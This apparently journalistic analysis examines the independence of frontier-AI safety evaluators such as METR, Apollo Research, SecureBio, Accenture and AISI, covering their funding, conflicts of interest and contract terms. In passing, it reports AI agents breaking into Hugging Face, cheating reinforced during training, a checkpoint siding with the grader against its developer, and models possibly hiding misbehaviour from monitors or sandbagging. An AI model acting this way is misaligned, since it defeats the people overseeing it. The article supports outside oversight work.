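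Accenture is the clearest case of an evaluator with other business to protect. It has about 9,000 clients and sells consulting on many subjects, including technology, security and finance. According to Anthropic, the two companies expanded their partnership in December 2025 and created a business group to help companies use Claude. Accenture will therefore test the safety of a product it also helps to sell.

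On the day Anthropic and Accenture announced their evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that organisations doing embedded evaluation "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. More clients would make Accenture's evaluation business less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still depend on developers as a group.

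Laws may soon create steadier demand. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance with its law and publish summaries. This requirement helps explain why investors are interested now. But MINT Research describes these as compliance audits, which can be much cheaper than capability evaluations, so the law might add many auditors without adding many people who test capabilities.

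### The comparison with capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the US technology companies with the largest capital budgets, planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. *Fortune* reported in October that Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about 10,400 times the $71 million that donors promised METR in six months.

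The ratio is a rough one, because the $740 billion is for one year and METR may receive its money over several. The companies also use some of the money for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and other things unrelated to frontier AI. And METR is only one evaluator. Changing these assumptions moves the ratio a long way:

| What is compared | Capital spending per dollar of testing money |
| --- | --- |
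| All $740 billion with METR's $71 million | $10,400 |
| The same, if METR receives the money over three years | $31,000 |
| Half the capital spending with METR's $71 million | $5,200 |
| All $740 billion with $566 million: METR's $71 million, AISI, CAISI, and $200 million each from Anthropic and Accenture | $1,300 |

The last row uses a deliberately high estimate of spending on outside testing. It treats METR's commitments as a single year's funding, counts everything AISI and CAISI do as testing, and assumes that Anthropic and Accenture spend their full expected investment on evaluation. Spending on the AI build-out is still more than a thousand times larger, so the conclusion that outside testing is tiny by comparison does not depend on the choice of figures.

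A more serious omission is developers' spending on their own safety work, which may be much larger than all of METR's funding. Anthropic has disclosed that 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety during a sample week in July 2026. If that week was typical, and research and development accounted for a quarter of the company's $8.95 billion computing and infrastructure bill in the first half of the year, safety would have used about $134 million of computing in those six months. That is nearly twice METR's commitments, before counting salaries. Some of the computing went to research rather than tests, and none of the work was independent, but leaving it out gives the impression that developers hardly examine their models.

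The ratio also cannot show whether METR has enough money, because evaluation costs do not rise in step with data centre costs. The worked example is a better guide, and it implies that METR's entire $71 million would pay for about 25 first-time evaluations with long attempts at full cost, or about 90 if developers kept supplying the tokens for free.

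## How to judge whether an evaluator is independent

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it. The developer supplies the model and often the tokens, and it may have employed some of the evaluator's staff or want to hire them. Anyone deciding how much weight to give an outside evaluation can start with seven questions about the evaluator. These questions don't cover what its contract allows it to see and publish.

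| Question | Where to look | What counts as failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays, and how much of the evaluator's income comes from the company it is testing? | Funding pages, tax returns, disclosures in each report | Payment depends on the findings, or losing the company's money would force the evaluator to cut staff |
| Who chose the evaluator? | Announcements, system cards, any law that requires the test | The company chose it alone and could have picked a more lenient one |
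| Who holds shares in the company or its competitors? | Conflict of interest statements, investment announcements | Someone working on the evaluation, or a close relative, holds shares, or a competitor controls the evaluator |
| What else does the evaluator sell to the company, or with it? | Both sides' press releases | The other business is worth more to the evaluator than the evaluation |
| Have its staff worked for the company, or might they soon? | Staff biographies, lists of contributors in system cards | Someone who left the company in the past four years, or is discussing a job there, helps decide the findings |
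| Do its staff have close personal ties to the company's staff? | Disclosures in each report | Someone judges the work of a partner, relative or close friend |
| Can the company end the relationship at will? | Published contract terms, laws | The company can withdraw access after an unwelcome finding |

If there is no public answer to a question, the entry should be "unknown", because an evaluator that discloses nothing has not passed.

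### Money, shares and jobs

There is no agreed limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. Suppose a nonprofit with an income of $4 million a year runs the cheaper evaluation from the worked example four times in a year for the same developer, at $400,000 each. It would get 40% of its income from that developer and would probably have to lay people off if it lost the work.

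This sum should also include free model use. If donors give METR $24 million a year and developers give it the tokens for one evaluation with long attempts, worth $2 million at the example's price, the developers supply about 8% of its resources. If they give it the tokens for seven such evaluations, their share rises to 37%.

An evaluator may not be independent even if the developer's payments are a small share of its revenue. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, that would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, and Accenture could easily manage without it. Accenture has more reason to protect its business helping companies adopt Claude. When NPR asked about this potential conflict, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention it.

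Donations can also create indirect ties to developers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Epoch AI's main donor, Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. TNW, a technology news site, reports that Coefficient Giving's projection of future safety funding assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. These ties are much weaker than a fee and don't give a developer control over any grant, but some evaluators may have more money to spend if the companies they examine do well.

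It is harder to tell from public records who chose the evaluator. Governments set up AISI and CAISI, and METR has tested some models without their developers' involvement, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in describing safety claims as relying entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. But before a release, the developer decides who gets the model, and outsiders rarely learn which evaluators it turned down. It is a useful sign of independence when a developer keeps working with an evaluator that has criticised it.

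Findings can also be distorted when a competitor of the company being evaluated owns shares in the evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites this case and notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of Goodfire's owners could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

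The four-year limit in the table comes from the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Bak-Coleman found staff at several evaluators who would have had competing interests to declare under a similar rule. One researcher had recently left OpenAI when he worked on METR's May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI's agents. Another had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card before he co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

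### The published standards

Several evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, have adopted AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a voluntary standard from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. An evaluator that follows it must obtain enough access and time, disclose conflicts of interest, keep control of its methods and analysis, and describe them well enough for readers to interpret the results. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator also answers a list of questions about the conditions it worked under.

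These answers can reveal poor conditions but don't improve them. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five for the Astra model, and that SecureBio had received four even after reducing the scope of its work.

Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has serious loopholes. Its question about employment covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator can answer "no" for someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month. The rule on control covers the developer under evaluation but not its competitors, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's stake. No specific question covers shares that an evaluator has given to his sister.

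These criticisms of the questions are fair, but AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An honest evaluator would report a job offer under that rule. METR seems to have done this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), when one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, but Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as his source for the talks. The specific questions still need fixing, because a general rule relies on each evaluator to recognise its own conflicts. For example, the AEF-1 answers for METR's May report did not mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI.

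Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stricter rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and they want a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They also call for standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These rules would close the loophole on recent and future jobs, though their summary of the proposal does not specify how long the wait should be.

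Brundage and colleagues separately grade how much confidence an audit can give, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company provides, and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company as a whole. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
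- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

An evaluator's independence score and its assurance level measure different things, so readers need to check both. An evaluator with no ties to a developer could still deliver only AAL-1 if it had to accept most of the developer's account of its own systems, and one with deep access might reach AAL-2 while its staff negotiated for jobs with the developer.

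Under its conflict of interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. METR told NPR that it had established the policy recently and that it weighs "required skills and potential bias". METR has a firmer rule against taking money from AI companies and from frontier developers' employees, but the rule, as stated on its website, does not cover investors. Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic in 2021, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's donors.

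Evaluators helped write the standards they are judged by. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, and staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it may help explain why AEF-1 is lenient about personal ties, which many evaluators have. The European Union may eventually supply an outside definition, since its Code of Practice already asks developers to use independent evaluators. The AI Office has held a workshop on what independence and qualifications to require, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

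### Should evaluators accept payment?

Evaluators disagree most openly about paid work. METR refuses it. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does others without payment, and discloses in each public report which applies. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and more established industries, at least until better arrangements exist.

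All of them reject payment that depends on the findings, as does the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter from researchers, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter would allow a developer to pay for an evaluation, but it would rule out evaluators that a developer owns or governs, and those with other significant business with developers.

A ban on payment by results is necessary but weak, because a developer can still decline to hire the evaluator again. An evaluator that charges only its costs has no profit to lose, but it still has to find other work for its staff. One that charges market prices has more to gain from the next contract, though it can also build up reserves that make it easier to lose a difficult client. As further safeguards, Apollo Research accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it removes anyone with a financial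 interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

The Forum's ban on other business is stricter, and Accenture does not appear to comply with it. The ban would also benefit many of the letter's signers, including the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, which compete with large consulting firms for this work. Their interest does not make the rule wrong, since an evaluator that helps sell a product has a reason to judge it leniently.

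### How FrontierMath's funding came out

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's independence concerned FrontierMath, a test made up of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI was paying for it.

On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was funding the project, and this became a public controversy in January 2025.

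Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, responded that the organisation should have been more transparent. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced, and he accepted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems.

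There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI ran the test itself, it already had the answers to most of the problems, and nobody outside the company could confirm the score. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI's higher score may still have been accurate, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different problem sets.

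Epoch AI made two main changes. It set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check whether a model did unusually well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It also promised to be open with contributors about funding and access from the start. Epoch AI now publicly commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and insists on full editorial independence over the work it publishes. OpenAI is still a client. In 2026, Epoch AI's list of projects includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and work on a related set of unsolved problems, both for OpenAI.

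A reader who applied the checklist in November 2024 would have found nothing about OpenAI under "who pays", and should have entered "unknown" rather than a pass. AEF-1's general rule on conflicts would have required disclosure, so a contract that forbade it would have forced Epoch AI to choose between meeting the standard and taking the money. The date of a disclosure also matters. Anyone who read the revised paper after o3's announcement could learn about the funding, but Epoch AI acknowledged it too late for the mathematicians who had already contributed.

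### METR, SecureBio and AISI compared

The table applies the checklist to a donor-funded nonprofit, a nonprofit that does some paid work, and a government institute.

| Question | METR | SecureBio | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Donors; developers give free tokens | Developers cover costs in some cases; share of income unknown | The UK government |
| Who chose it? | Developers, for tests of unreleased models | Developers, for tests of unreleased models | The government, but developers must agree to each test |
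| Shares | Promises to reduce or disclose conflicts | Promises to disclose conflicts | Unknown for most staff |
| Other services | No paid services to developers | Runs its private tests for developers | None sold to developers |
| Past and future jobs | Some recent developer staff; one evaluator in job talks | Unknown | Chief technology officer once worked at OpenAI |
| Personal ties | Close relationships with developers' staff; shared office building | Unknown | Unknown |
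| Can the developer end it? | Yes | Yes | It can withhold models, but not AISI's budget |

METR does best among the nonprofits on money and appears to do worst on personal ties, partly because it discloses more. A simple count of failures would therefore favour evaluators that disclose less. In the report NPR examined, METR wrote that free access and its work on unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some developers' staff. SecureBio's entries for jobs and personal ties are blank because its published principles refer to a separate conflict policy, so the blanks don't show that it has no such ties.

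SecureBio has some protection against pressure from the developers that pay it. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and developers cannot remove results for being unfavourable. It also keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. A model trained on the shared tasks would probably score suspiciously higher on them. Epoch AI added the same safeguard to FrontierMath after the dispute.

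AISI is the only one of the three that receives no funding from developers. But the government that funds it has interests in the industry, such as the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised for its biosecurity lab. As civil servants, AISI's staff must declare relevant interests to their department, but the public normally cannot see those declarations.

Because the three have different weaknesses, a finding that METR and AISI reach separately deserves more trust than a finding from either one alone. But the two are not completely separate, since AISI is one of METR's funders and both depend on developers for early access.

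### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the evaluators that developers should embed, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do that job because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic gave six METR employees access the following month, so the argument now applies to an actual arrangement.

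Gyges relies largely on METR's own disclosures about personal ties. He compares METR's staff to accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks that, by this standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

METR's defenders can reply that people with the necessary skills are scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means they have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. CAISI lost its director Collin Burns over such a tie. Disclosed friendships also differ from payment, which supports the whole organisation. When a friendship affects particular evaluators, METR could assign someone else.

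That reply explains why METR has conflicts but does not remove them. METR also disclosed that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff, so it had not assigned someone else in every case. Readers can't easily correct for these relationships without knowing which conclusions each person influenced. METR could make its disclosures more useful by stating each conflicted person's role and whether a colleague without such ties had checked the work.

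METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its social ties are. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to the review, a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's November review found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic probably would not have written either review.

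These reviews show that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public. They are weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding could delay a major release, because it agreed in the November review that catastrophic risks were low. Outsiders also cannot see any criticism that METR decided not to make.

Gyges's point about size is easier to check. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are more than 12% of its workforce. Placing six at each of five developers would take more than 60%. Six people can investigate particular questions in depth, but they cannot watch everything a large developer does. METR can use its new donations to hire, but it would then face the talent shortage that its defenders cite.

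METR's lack of authority is the most serious problem. A bank cannot refuse its supervisors access, because their powers come from law, but Anthropic could end METR's access without breaking its own safety policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after unflattering findings, but the letter is not binding.

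Ending the arrangement would hurt Anthropic, because many people would suspect that METR had found something bad. Anthropic could avoid much of that suspicion by gradually giving METR less time or information. If Anthropic's power to withdraw access disqualifies METR as a check on the company, it also disqualifies SecureBio, Accenture and AISI, because none of them has a legal right to test Anthropic's unreleased models.

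Gyges is therefore right that METR is not comparable to a bank supervisor, and METR has said that it did not mean to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has already disclosed things about Anthropic's risk reports that Anthropic had not, and employee-like access gives it a chance to find more. However, if METR found a serious danger and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish only what its agreement allowed and could not make the company stop.

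## How contracts set what evaluators may see and publish

METR accepts no compensation for its model evaluations, but it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the results. METR said in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

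OpenAI does not seem to have used that right. METR had an informal understanding with the company that the review would only look for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But a developer that dislikes a finding can abandon an informal understanding, and readers might never hear about it. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

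### What a contract can limit

A contract usually starts with the scope, meaning the questions the evaluator may investigate. MINT Research reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI covered that subject in its own account, where it found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common in one of the training runs behind the model and wrote that training had then reinforced the behaviour. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of this possible cause of the break-in.

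Depth of access varies just as much. From shallowest to deepest, a developer might offer:

- the public interface, with the same safeguards that customers get
- a version with the safeguards weakened or removed
- the model's full written reasoning, which may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming
- checkpoints from the middle of training, along with the training data
- internal records, such as monitoring logs, incident reports and staff messages

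For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about some internal incidents. METR still could not check whether further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitors. It said a traditional evaluation before release cannot validate this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

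Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training itself. It argues that a tendency to scheme against the developer could appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the final checkpoint, the one everybody tests. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The experiment shows that results can depend heavily on which checkpoint the evaluator gets, though not that such tendencies later vanish. Apollo Research hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if developers accepted its argument.

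Time can matter as much as access. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data (*Reuters' Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to base their report on the incomplete set. Even with six days, they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

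The remaining terms concern publication. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model got past a developer's monitoring in 12 of 40 attempts. If the developer has a right of approval, it can stop the whole report, but if it can only redact, it might remove the numbers and the method and leave the conclusion. Readers would then need to know that something important was missing, so it matters whether the contract lets the evaluator tell them.

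Evaluators do not always comment on missing evidence, even when they could. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### The contract terms OpenAI published

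OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. The evaluator is "Supplier" in some excerpts and "Researcher" in another, so the excerpts probably come from more than one contract. A particular evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms.

The publication clause lets the evaluator use its work non-commercially for research, academic publication and education, provided it does not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. The evaluator must also get OpenAI's written approval before it publishes or discloses anything. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI to reply and does not limit its reasons for refusing. Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI describes its reviews as checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those grounds are narrower than the clause allows, but a developer could still call an interpretation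 inaccurate because it disagrees with it.

The next sentence defines confidential information to include the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the evaluator wants to publish. The restriction can continue after a launch because the definition also covers individual "versions and snapshots". If an evaluator tests one checkpoint in May and OpenAI releases a later one in June, the May results would still be confidential in July, because OpenAI never released the checkpoint that produced them. The same would apply to a version without safeguards, which OpenAI would be unlikely to release at all, so the clause restricts some of the most useful results for longest.

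A separate, broader confidentiality clause covers the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work product, and any information about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator obtains during the work. The evaluator may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that the evaluator received from someone entitled to share it. Under this clause alone, an evaluator that found a serious danger could not warn a government agency or another developer without permission, although other clauses or whistleblower laws might allow it.

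The excerpt that refers to a "Researcher" is less restrictive. Its confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The researcher may also include results in a non-commercial publication if they come from a version that OpenAI has released to the public. For results from unreleased versions, the researcher needs written approval or has to wait. Two years is a long wait in this field. An evaluator that received confidential results about o3 in December 2024, when OpenAI first presented it, would only now be free to publish them.

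None of these excerpts gives the evaluator a right to announce that OpenAI refused approval or removed a finding. If the terms are confidential, the evaluator may not even be able to tell readers that OpenAI had a right of approval. METR did disclose this right in the GPT-5.6 post, but OpenAI had approved that post.

Developers have good reasons to want some of this protection. An evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's methods to another, and METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, they refer to it by a codename, and the developer's identity is secret too. A contract could protect this kind of information without giving the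 developer control over the evaluator's conclusions.

### How METR arranged its first Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to separate what it could see from what it could publish in its May 2026 assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

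The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. These terms were clearly better than those for GPT-5.6, which METR evaluated a month after the report came out. A developer can evidently accept better terms for one project and then return to its standard contract for the next.

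However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. If a fifth developer had joined and then left because its private report was alarming, the public report would have looked the same. Readers therefore can't tell whether the four that stayed were the ones with the least to hide.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to point out a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. Readers therefore know that METR thought the redactions didn't undermine its conclusions, but they can't judge for themselves how much the missing details mattered.

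METR openly said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which is normal editing. Its effort to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between companies on safety is more worrying, because a regulator or customer would want to know which of the four was doing worst.

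Similar concerns affected the Hugging Face report in August. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. Their worry was reasonable, since OpenAI had no duty to let them in, but such worries allow a developer to influence a report without invoking any clause in the contract.

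### The September pledges and the October negotiations

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made much stronger promises. Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with "employee-like access", and the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

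In negotiations with evaluators, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The companies were worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they worked. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule had applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

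Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had made clear to familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October.

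### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluators, and Reuters described them the same day. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights, plus access comparable to an employee's. The six METR staff at Anthropic are the only evaluators in the third tier.

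Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to *UA.News' Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The team still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Withholding architecture details could matter if a new design made a model harder to monitor, for example by moving more of its reasoning out of readable text.

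Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can publicly describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. OpenAI's published excerpts from 2025 contain no such right.

Anthropic's lower tier for outside evaluators does not meet the company's own standard. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio, which is in the lower tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report but needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger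 publication rights after the review.

### OpenAI's four embedded evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, each with a different task and terms. *ITPro's OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to share "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the task, these include unfinished models, the data behind them, and OpenAI's own code and monitoring tools. OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord.

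| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | Wider than the first tier | More information than the first tier | No approval; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR, six people) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff, with three exclusions | No approval; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
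| OpenAI and Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Four claims about whether models work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment is not yet final | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
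| OpenAI and Transluce (six weeks) | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | No public results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The inner workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research's agreement has the most detailed published terms. Its four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Claims this specific are useful because Apollo Research could find evidence against any of them. It must also report the questions it could not assess.

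OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, according to the UA.News article *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone OpenAI has not chosen approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

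Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that a monitoring system had been down for a week, Apollo Research could report the outage only after finding the gap in the logs or getting OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule prevents the publication of rumours. But staff are most useful to evaluators when they know something that the records don't show, and OpenAI can keep that information out of the report.

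METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed in October. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks OpenAI chose four good evaluators and is glad it let them in voluntarily. But he argues the arrangement is "nothing like employee level". The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may speak to. He also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

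OpenAI defends the programme as a first phase. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurances, saying that evaluators are getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

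Mowshowitz is right about employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. An OpenAI researcher who had no Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues would not have normal employee access. OpenAI has come closer to its pledge on editorial independence, because it has promised Apollo Research not to redact findings for being unfavourable. Its ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is harder to reconcile with that pledge.

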